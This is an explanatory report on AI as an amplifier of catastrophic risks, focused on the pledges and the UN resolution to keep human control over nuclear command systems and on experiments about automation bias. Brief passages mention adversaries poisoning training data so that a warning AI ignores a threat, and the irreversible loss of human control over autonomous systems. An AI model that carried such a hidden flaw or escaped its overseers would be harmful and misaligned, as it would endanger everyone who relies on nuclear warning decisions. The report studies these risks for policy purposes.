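# Whether governance and human oversight can keep AI from worsening nuclear, climate and inequality risks

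## How AI could worsen other catastrophic risks, and what oversight is meant to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks for which people normally use judgement, such as recognising a face, writing a letter, forecasting electricity demand or recommending whether to pay a claim. A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or gravely harm people worldwide, such as nuclear war or extreme climate change. Researchers long studied the two subjects separately, but governments now include AI among catastrophic risks. RAND (2024) assessed such risks over the next 30 years for the US Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA. The assessment covered six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

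Researchers differ on how bad a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the loss of a tenth of the world's population or a lasting change in humanity's course, though they concede that the number is arbitrary. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets a lower threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order. Covid-19, which killed between 6 and 20 million people, meets Chin's threshold but falls roughly a hundredfold short of the UNDRR briefing's death threshold. Nuclear war could meet both. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to starve up to 5 billion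 people. Whether inequality belongs on the list is more doubtful, as the case on inequality discusses.

### Direct cause or amplifier

AI might itself be the danger. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a widely noticed warning published in *Science* in 2024, lists malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems among the possible outcomes, and notes that researchers do not agree on how to manage them. AI might also act as a risk amplifier, making another danger more likely, more severe or harder to respond to, whether or not AI is dangerous by itself. A rough test for telling these apart is whether the danger would exist without AI, as nuclear missiles on alert would and a runaway AI system would not.

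The test does not sort every case. A terrorist who designs a virus with an AI model's help is adding to an existing pandemic risk, yet the model also contributes to the harm. Still, the distinction affects where one would look for a remedy. If the AI itself is the danger, the obvious place to intervene is the AI, particularly what it can do. If AI amplifies another risk, the remedy may lie in a military procedure, a power grid or a benefits office. In Chin's climate example, the hazard is the energy-hungry data centre, and running a more or less capable model there would not change its emissions.

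AI can amplify other catastrophic risks in three ways. It might raise the likelihood of nuclear war if software speeds up the assessment of an apparent attack and leaves leaders less time to discover that the alarm is false. It might make climate change more severe if data centres draw their power from coal and gas. And it might weaken a society's response to almost any crisis if it moves income from wage earners to the owners of machines, so that people lose trust in government when it needs them to cooperate.

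### Where the idea comes from

The basic concept, the existential risk factor, comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord defines it as a situation or event that may not threaten humanity's future directly but makes an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse without recovery) more likely, or reduces people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push them to use or develop weapons of mass destruction. Ord's definition leaves out severity, which matters more for a danger like climate change that can be more or less severe.

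*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies Ord's concept of a risk factor to AI that people were already using, whereas most writing on AI and extinction had assumed machines at or above human level. Its diagram links existing AI to the recognised sources of existential risk through intermediate causes: cybersecurity, social media, and the relations of states with each other, with companies and with citizens.

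They argue that rivalry over AI could make nuclear war more likely. States that see AI as a contest spend more on it and trust each other less. If the contest between two nuclear-armed states turns military, a first strike becomes more probable, and AI-assisted hacking may add to the risk by giving one side a better view of the other's secrets. They also argue that AI could worsen climate change, both indirectly and directly. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and it favours whatever holds attention. False claims spread as a result, and a public that cannot agree on the danger does not support measures against it. The direct effect is the carbon dioxide emitted in generating electricity to train models, which they illustrate with an estimate of 300 tonnes for a single language model. The world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year, so in 2022 the climate claim rested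 mainly on misinformation and on the expectation that AI's emissions would grow.

Rivalry between states ranks as the most worrying connection in the diagram because it bears on five of the six sources of risk. But this ranking only counts the lines in the diagram, which don't show how strong each effect is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen themselves call such comparisons "speculative at best" and present the whole paper as a hypothesis.

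A year later, Stauffer and colleagues reached a similar view by asking experts. UNDRR and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies where one of the researchers works, had already catalogued 302 hazards, from flash floods to pesticides. The team reviewed the literature on catastrophic risk, surveyed specialists in UNDRR's networks, used 254 of the responses, and held two expert consultations. For each hazard, they compared how many respondents thought it could escalate into a global catastrophe with how many thought it could not. All 26 who judged international armed conflict said it could, while 38 said flash floods could and 39 said they could not. The ten highest-ranked hazards included armed conflict, deadly pandemics and nuclear winter.

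The catalogue included neither AI nor climate change. Respondents named both as missing, and Stauffer and colleagues added them as the two processes with the most potential to create, modify or amplify the other hazards. This is the most official statement of the amplifier idea, but respondents did not vote on AI as they did on floods, so it has no agreement score. Even where a score exists, it records what a few dozen specialists believe about the possibility of escalation, not how probable escalation is.

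In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, asks what happens when several harms from AI arrive together. Bales makes three claims. The first is that AI will cause a number of distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, lost wages and concentrated wealth. The second is that these harms will interact, so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. For example, if disinformation alone did two units of damage and unemployment alone did three, together they would do far more than five. The third is that the total could be large enough to be an existential catastrophe.

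Bales argues that these risks interact because some harms damage a society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can produce a class of ambitious people who see no way to rise within the system and find popular support for overthrowing it. Repeated emergencies can use up money, staff and patience, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people can avoid problems by paying for private clinics and gated streets, so they have less reason to fix them. Disinformation can leave the public unable to agree that a problem exists.

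Bales concedes that one harm could also prevent others, since a dramatic accident could frighten governments into careful regulation. He claims only that the bad outcome is plausible enough to study, not that it is probable. His paper leaves out AI's effect on the climate, and it mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society would be more exposed to nuclear war or a pandemic. The footnote follows from the mechanism he describes, though, and it is the best account so far of why inequality might belong in a discussion of nuclear risk.

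### The rival view: AI may reduce the same risks

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could help people respond to existential risks, but set these benefits aside. Bales does the same. This is reasonable when writing about what might go wrong, but it means that both papers describe only the harms. Someone who thinks that AI will make power grids cleaner, warning systems more accurate and medicine cheaper could accept every path in the diagram and still expect the world to be safer overall.

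This optimism has plenty of published support, at least in the number of studies. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies and classified them by whether they reported mostly good or mostly bad effects. Of the 523 environmental studies, 82% were positive and 8% negative. The 768 studies of well-being were almost evenly split. Those on income and health tended to be positive, but in 57% of the studies on inequality, researchers expected AI to make it worse.

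A count of studies is a poor guide to the size of an effect, and the reviewers explain that this count depends on what the studies examine. Most environmental papers test a particular application, often one that engineers built to save energy, and 92% of those are positive. Only 11% of environmental studies look at systemic effects, such as the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it. Of these, 53% are positive, a majority that still supports the rival view, but much more weakly. The review's main search also stopped at the end of 2024.

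Sceptics can fairly cite one finding on nuclear war. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), RAND researchers explored how AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons and, in a passage reproduced by the news site The Sociable, reported "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This finding does not rule out AI causing a nuclear war that killed a billion people, which would pass the threshold of a tenth of the world's population but fall far short of extinction.

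### The argument for governance

People who accept that AI amplifies these dangers usually go on to say that the world needs rules and human control. The step is longer than it looks. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. AI makes an existing catastrophic risk more likely, more severe or harder to respond to.
2. Competition and markets will not correct this, because others bear the harm.
3. Principles, institutions and human decisions can interrupt the path from AI to harm.
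4. People can build them in time.

To refute the claim that AI worsens a particular risk, one would have to show that AI does more to reduce that risk than to increase it, or that its effect is too small to matter. The answer could differ between risks, since AI could worsen inequality without changing the odds of nuclear war.

The claim about markets rests on the idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A company with a data centre pays for its electricity but not for the flood damage its emissions may contribute to on another continent. Evidence that firms or governments had limited such harm voluntarily, because doing so benefited them, would count against the premise. The premise fits nuclear weapons less well, since a leader who starts a nuclear war can expect to suffer from it and so has a reason for caution even without regulation. Rivalry could override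 that caution, because each side might automate for fear of falling behind even if both would prefer that neither did.

Chin offers the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, as a precedent for using rules to interrupt the path. Refrigerator owners and manufacturers had been harming people everywhere, and governments agreed to stop it. The comparison is loose because the treaty dealt with a known group of substances, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that very few governments want to phase out. The premise that rules can interrupt the path would fail if people obeyed a rule and the harm went on as before, or if human overseers with the power to stop a system regularly let its mistakes through.

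Rules can also come too late. Scientists proposed the mechanism of ozone depletion in 1974, governments signed a treaty in 1987, and it entered into force in 1989. Fifteen years is a long time in AI, and a later section covers the tendency of technology to outrun its rules, which writers on regulation call the pacing problem. The politics have also worsened. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe, at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. Its experts blamed great-power competition for undermining cooperation on nuclear war, climate change and AI. A harm that arrives before the rule and that no later rule can undo would refute the premise. Lateness is therefore much worse for a missile launch, which nobody can reverse, than for money wrongly taken from a claimant, which a government can repay.

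### Principles, institutions and human oversight

The word "governance" covers several things, which is one reason people who argue about it misunderstand each other. Ethical principles are statements of what people ought to do, such as "treat claimants fairly" or "a human must decide on the use of nuclear weapons", but they are not binding by themselves. Institutions are the laws, agreements, regulators, courts and treaty bodies that turn a principle into a duty and act when someone ignores it. A governance framework is a set of principles, laws, standards or agreements, together with the bodies that apply them.

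Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, overrule or stop an automated system when it is used. For example, a welfare agency might use software to find people it has overpaid. Fair treatment is the principle, a statute and an appeal tribunal are the institutions, and a caseworker who can review and cancel a repayment demand provides the oversight.

Oversight comes in several forms, which differ in when the person acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, as when a caseworker signs off each debt letter before it goes out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This is quicker, but it depends on the person noticing problems in time. Some writers also speak of a human in command, meaning that people decide whether to use the system, for what purpose, and when to switch it off. In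 review after the event, a person re-examines a decision because someone appealed or an auditor selected it. Review suits decisions that can be reversed, such as a debt letter, but is useless for a missile launch.

Having a person in one of these positions does not guarantee oversight. A caseworker who has 30 seconds per file, cannot see how the software reached its figure and has a manager who frowns on delays can satisfy the formal requirement by approving every letter. By the definition above, this caseworker barely oversees anything, because they neither understand nor question the software's output.

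Even overseers with time and authority may defer too much to a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence in plain view shows it is wrong. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Deference alone does not prove bias, since relying on a good instrument is sensible. Greater reliability can also make oversight harder, because overseers see fewer errors and so have less practice and motivation for catching the next one. Researchers have tested how strong automation bias is among officials and military advisers, and the cases on nuclear crises and European law report their experiments.

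### Four questions for every case

The ten cases below range from a United Nations vote on nuclear command to the automated recovery of welfare debts. The same four questions apply to each: how AI worsens the risk, which rule is meant to stop it, whether the rule or the human check works, and whether it came in time.

The questions follow the premises fairly closely, but none directly covers whether competition and markets would have solved the problem on their own. We discuss that alongside the rule, because what companies and governments did before they were required to act is usually the best evidence available. In every case, we consider under the first question whether AI could reduce the danger. A rule that slows a harmful use of AI may also slow a helpful one, and for some of these risks it is not obvious which effect is larger.

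## The pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands

A chain of sensors, computers, communication links and people connects the first sign of a nuclear attack to the launch of a missile in reply. Governments call this chain nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) describe NC3 as connected systems for situational awareness, planning, decision-making, managing forces and carrying out commands.

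The chain begins with early warning, in which satellites detect the heat of rising missiles and radars track their flight. Analysts and their software then judge whether the signals mean an attack, a test or a fault. Military advisers tell the leader what is happening and which responses are available, and the leader decides. Communication links carry the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine before they obey. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so all the steps before the decision may have to happen within a few minutes.

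One of the best-known near misses happened at the warning stage. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. No Soviet leader had to decide whether to launch. A pledge to leave launch decisions to humans would still have allowed the Soviet military to replace Petrov with software.

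### What AI could change in the chain

In the preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), states expressed concern that AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could reduce human control, distort the information leaders act on and leave them less time to decide. It could also malfunction, give intruders access or produce false output, any of which might lead to the accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

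Mennesson and Harjani explain why nuclear warning is especially difficult for AI. Current systems learn from large numbers of examples, but there are few examples of nuclear attack. Developers must therefore rely heavily on simulations, and a system that does well in simulation may fail in a real crisis. An adversary might also tamper with the training data so that the system ignores a certain threat, and its owners might not notice until the threat arrived. A model's recommendation can also look more objective than a colleague's, so operators under pressure may rely on it too much.

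AI could also make the chain safer. Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, note in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) that better information processing could improve early warning, cut false alarms and perhaps prevent an accidental launch. A better classifier might not have mistaken sunlight for missiles in 1983. Warning sensors observe space launches and missile tests all the time, so a military can partly test this benefit by counting how often its software mistakes one for an attack, but it has no way to measure how often the software would miss or misread a real attack.

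Nuclear-armed states keep mostly secret how far they have gone in adding AI to NC3. ORF reproduces a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources on the subject by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank. Sources from all three countries describe uses for AI in early warning and in supporting command decisions. The Russian sources go furthest, describing AI as already supporting daily decisions and the management of combat operations, and as useful for planning retaliation. Such writing is better evidence of what militaries want than of what they have installed. Chinese strategists have also warned against trusting these systems too much.

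### The first promises

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their pledge jointly in 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (these three, China and Russia) and commits its other members not to have nuclear weapons. The General Assembly later quoted the British and French promise to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised in similar words to keep a human in the loop.

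The word "informing" extends the pledge well beyond the moment of launch, because satellite warnings and an adviser's list of options also inform a decision. But the governments themselves decide which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean anything from re-examining the raw radar data to reading a summary on a screen.

China joined a narrower promise two years later. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden, who had about two months left in office, and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The affirmation mattered because the two countries were rivals and China had not signed the Western paper. It was also easy to give, since both militaries could still automate how they detect an attack, assess it and get advice on how to respond.

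### Resolution 80/23

The General Assembly took up the question in 2025, when Mexico proposed a resolution with five other countries. The United Nations' catalogue entry for the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists them as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Mexico's delegate told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that consultations had begun in July and that the text would cost nothing and create no new mechanism, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

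The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. Its four operative paragraphs all apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" or prepare the next debate:

1. The Assembly demands that human control and oversight continue over NC3 systems, including those that contain AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice, and under which NC3 systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States should voluntarily tell relevant forums how they do this, as far as national security allows.
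3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps by which rivals lower the chance of misreading each other.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2026.

"Demands" is a strong verb for a non-binding text. The second paragraph may also address fewer states than it appears to, because in UN usage "nuclear-weapon States" normally means the five that the NPT recognises, excluding India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

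The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear powers, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although four had already made their own promises of human control.

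Mennesson and Harjani summarise the reasons. Russia thought it premature to discuss the matter in the Assembly before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan objected that the text covered only NC3, leaving out other risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and did not account for differences in how states manage these systems and how much they disclose. Mennesson and Harjani report no reason for India. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record of the session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea.

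The Western objection describes the text accurately. The preamble mentions opportunities from AI only for disarmament, such as checking that a state has dismantled its warheads. But omitting other opportunities may not have justified a vote against, because none of the four demands would stop a state from using AI to improve its warning radars under human supervision.

Reaching Critical Will records that the Assembly voted separately on the preamble's description of AI's technical limits, which passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions, and on the 2026 agenda item, which passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. It did not vote separately on the demand for human control. This suggests, but does not prove, that opponents objected more to the account of AI's faults and the prospect of more UN debate than to the principle of human control.

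Not all of them objected to UN debate on military AI. On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on the subject by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed that one too, but Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of a regime for "centralized control over a critical technology", although the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. The broader resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI and its effects on peace and security (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

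### The year after the vote

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. The NPT review conference ended without consensus in May, and states mentioned that failure in the disarmament resolution that Japan steered through the First Committee in October, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Any agreement on AI in NC3 would therefore have to come from governments that had just let their main arms-control treaty lapse.

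It is unclear whether the Assembly voted on a successor to resolution 80/23 that autumn. States could propose one under the agenda item but did not have to.

On 19 October 2026 India's delegate to the First Committee, the member of parliament Manish Tewari, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and endorsed the principle that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times (2026) reported. India had abstained ten months earlier, so this moved it closer to the resolution's sponsors. It probably gave up little by doing so. Patil and Rawat see few signs that India will automate its NC3 in the short to medium term, because its politicians guard their control over nuclear weapons and its military AI industry is young.

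A better opportunity came a month later, when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Russia could have joined the affirmation that China and the United States had made two years before, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. In the first three of its four points, the leaders committed themselves to reforming the UN, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

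Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The remark has no visible connection to nuclear command. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents is a separate, later case. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could cover AI in warning systems, but the leaders set no timetable for those talks. Putin acknowledged that the summit statement had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

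On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They warned about AI in "early warning systems" and in command, control and communications, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The parties' appeal covers early warning, which the American and Chinese affirmation leaves out, but none of the parties has a warning system of this kind to put under human control.

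### How much of the chain the promises cover

| Statement | Nuclear-armed states behind it | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint policy, 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision |
| Affirmation, November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | None | All NC3 systems |
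| Statement in the First Committee, October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Call by the ban-treaty parties, December 2026 | None | Nuclear weapons, with early warning named as a source of risk |

China and India have promised only to keep the launch decision itself in human hands. Suppose that software detects an attack, rates it as 98% certain and recommends a retaliatory strike, and the president has four minutes to respond. If the president says yes, a human has made the decision and the government has kept its narrow promise. But nobody in Petrov's role has checked the warning, and the president, the only person left in the chain, has no independent way to find out that the satellites mistook sunlight for missiles. The next case covers experiments on how leaders and officers treat such advice.

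Resolution 80/23 would rule out that arrangement if "oversight" has the full sense given in the introduction, but the Assembly did not define the word. Mennesson and Harjani list what qualifies as oversight as an open question, along with how to define human control and how to hold anyone accountable for systems that governments keep secret. Until states settle these questions, a government could claim to comply because an officer is present when the machine is used.

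### Why nobody can check

Arms control has usually dealt with objects that are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in port, and under New START American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases until 2020. Software can't be checked from a photograph, because the same computer in the same bunker could run a program that waits for an officer or one that does not.

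On-site inspection would face other problems. Mennesson and Harjani point out that militaries deliberately keep NC3 systems isolated and opaque. A state that opened its code to a rival would reveal where to attack, and technicians could still install a different version after the inspectors left. No nuclear-armed state has published a method for showing others that it keeps its promise, and the Assembly asked only for voluntary information.

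Nobody can verify how much AI a rival has put into its nuclear forces. Patil and Rawat report that this feeds the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like threats to another, and that non-nuclear states are worried about it. A government that suspects its opponent of having automated its response is the least likely to be convinced by an unverifiable pledge, and may shorten its own procedures to keep up.

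Even without proof that a state is keeping the pledge, it might help if its government published the steps at which a person must act, what happens if that person disagrees with the machine, and what the system does when communications fail. Rivals could compare this description with their own intelligence and ask about any discrepancies. The resolution's second and third paragraphs contain measures of this kind, but the resolution does not oblige states to take them.

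### Whether the promise can work without checks

Defenders of the pledge can answer that verification is too high a standard, because a norm may work inside a government even without foreign inspectors. If doctrine requires an officer to assess every warning, the defence ministry can write that into its contracts, engineers will build a console that lets the officer reject an alarm, and instructors will train people to use it. A later government that wanted to remove the officer would have to change the doctrine and the equipment, probably over the military's objections.

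Four of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states voted against the text even though it was non-binding. Mennesson and Harjani see this as a sign that the nuclear powers take norms seriously, and suggest that these four states wanted to guard against the expectations the text might create. That is plausible, but habit may explain much of the opposition. Reaching Critical Will's record shows that France, the United Kingdom and the United States asked for votes on a series of other nuclear disarmament texts in the same session, so their opposition to this one may have little to do with AI.

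Leaders' self-interest is a stronger safeguard than the pledge itself. No leader wants a machine that can start a nuclear war without their approval, least of all an autocrat who worries about losing power to his own generals. Governments might keep launch decisions in human hands even without the pledge.

The incentive is weaker, however, for a leader who fears dying in the first minutes of an attack and may want retaliation to go ahead regardless. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that purpose. It could pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act. Better and faster missiles could again tempt governments to remove such officers from the process.

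Self-interest also gives states much less reason to limit AI in warning and advice. Faster analysis leaves a leader more of the available half hour to think, and a state that refuses it may fear falling behind one that uses it. The second premise of the argument for governance, that competition will not correct the problem, looks sound here. The promises on launch came early, since no state is known to have given AI the power to fire. But the Russian sources in Saltini's comparison describe AI that was already in use for warning and decision support before the Assembly had voted on anything.

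### The objection that the weapons are the danger

Many who support human control think it misses the main problem. A person with full control of NC3 can start a nuclear war out of anger, miscalculation or bad information, without any AI involved. The resolution's sponsors agree. Mexico's delegate said when introducing it that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would remove the risk, and the Assembly wrote much the same into the preamble. Xi also said at Shenzhen that states should ban and destroy the weapons completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*, a Romanian report on the summit. But China has rejected three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal of more than 600 warheads is far smaller than the American and Russian stockpiles of more than 5,000 each.

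The objection is right that the danger comes from the arsenals. AI amplifies that danger, and its effect would be irrelevant if the arsenals were eliminated. But elimination is not close, and the events of 2026 moved it further away. In the meantime, a measure that makes an accidental launch somewhat less likely is worth having, provided that governments do not offer it in place of disarmament. The Assembly anticipated this risk and wrote that such measures are no substitute for disarmament.

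States could also take missiles off high alert, so that launching them required hours of preparation instead of minutes. This middle course would protect human judgement more directly than a rule about software, because an officer or a president would have time to question a warning, whether it came from a person or a program. India has proposed steps of this kind in a UN resolution since 1998. The General Assembly adopted it in 2025 by 117 votes to 50, with more than five times as many votes against as the resolution on AI received.

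## AI advice in a nuclear crisis

Leaving the final decision on a nuclear launch to a person makes the world safer only if that person can tell a mistaken warning from a real one. American and Soviet officers did this at least three times in the Cold War, when computers were much simpler than today's, by relying on something other than the warning.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed the same thing. Data from a test scenario designed to look real had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not on board. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite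 and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines and, seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and did not match those on the Pentagon's screens, and the sensors showed no missiles. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap computer chip in the equipment that passed NORAD's messages to other command posts. The messages should have reported zero missiles, but the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

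Stanislav Petrov had a harder problem in September 1983, because the Soviet satellite system rated its warning of five missiles as highly reliable. Soviet radars could not yet check the warning, because missiles that far away would still have been below their horizon. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted such a new system. Within minutes he judged the warning false, and the radars later confirmed this. In later interviews he put the odds that it was real at about even, and said that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed it on.

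The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose between the sensors and the screens, so officers could expose them by asking the sensor stations what they saw. In 1983 the sensor itself was wrong, and Petrov had to rely on his idea of how a war would start. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into a single score could prevent both kinds of check. Officers would no longer see that two sources disagreed, and someone like Petrov who saw only "98% likely" would have no details of the attack to compare with his expectations.

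### How often an alarm means an attack

A calculation shows why a good warning system still needs a sceptical reviewer. Its figures are invented for illustration, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given period, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without an attack. Over 10,000 periods one would expect one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and ten false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean an attack about one time in eleven:

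P(attack given alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

An officer who knows only that the system detects 99% of attacks could take this alarm as near-certain proof. But the chance that the alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was before it sounded. If a crisis raises that likelihood to 1 in 100, the same alarm would be correct about 91% of the time. A leader who already expects an attack will interpret the alarm very differently from one who does not, and they cannot use sensor readings to determine who is right. Petrov's alarm came less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very bad.

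A human reviewer who judges the evidence independently and rejects 95% of the machine's false alarms lets 5% through. An equally skilled reviewer who defers to the machine half the time lets through 52.5%, which is all of the false alarms in the half where they defer and 5% of the rest. The table also shows what would happen if engineers cut the system's false-alarm rate to a tenth.

| False alarms per 10,000 periods | Reviewer | False alarms accepted |
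|---|---|---|
| 10 | Independent | 0.5 |
| 10 | Defers half the time | 5.25 |
| 1 | Independent | 0.05 |
| 1 | Defers half the time | 0.525 |

A tenfold improvement in the machine would do no good if it turned an independent reviewer into one who defers half the time. There is some reason to expect people to defer more as machines improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

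The example leaves out the opposite error, in which the reviewer rejects a real alarm. Militaries worry a great deal about this error, which is one reason a reviewer may feel pressure to accept the machine's alarm.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

To test how often people defer to advice, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was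 right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people who knew somewhat more and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Skill at the task mattered too. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every round right.

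These figures count everyone who switched answers, including people who dropped a wrong answer for a right one, so they do not measure automation bias directly. The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues separates switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

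This is encouraging evidence against the fear that soldiers will do whatever an AI system recommends. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that training caused the difference. The cadets were all American, had chosen a military career, and took the test three years after the civilians, by which time many more people had used AI. They were also future junior officers identifying aircraft in a classroom survey.

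The order of events in the experiment may matter even more. Every participant gave their own answer before receiving the machine's, but a duty officer at a warning centre usually starts with the machine's answer, because the alarm prompts them to look. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook a danger when the machine raises no alarm, which at a warning centre would mean missing a real attack.

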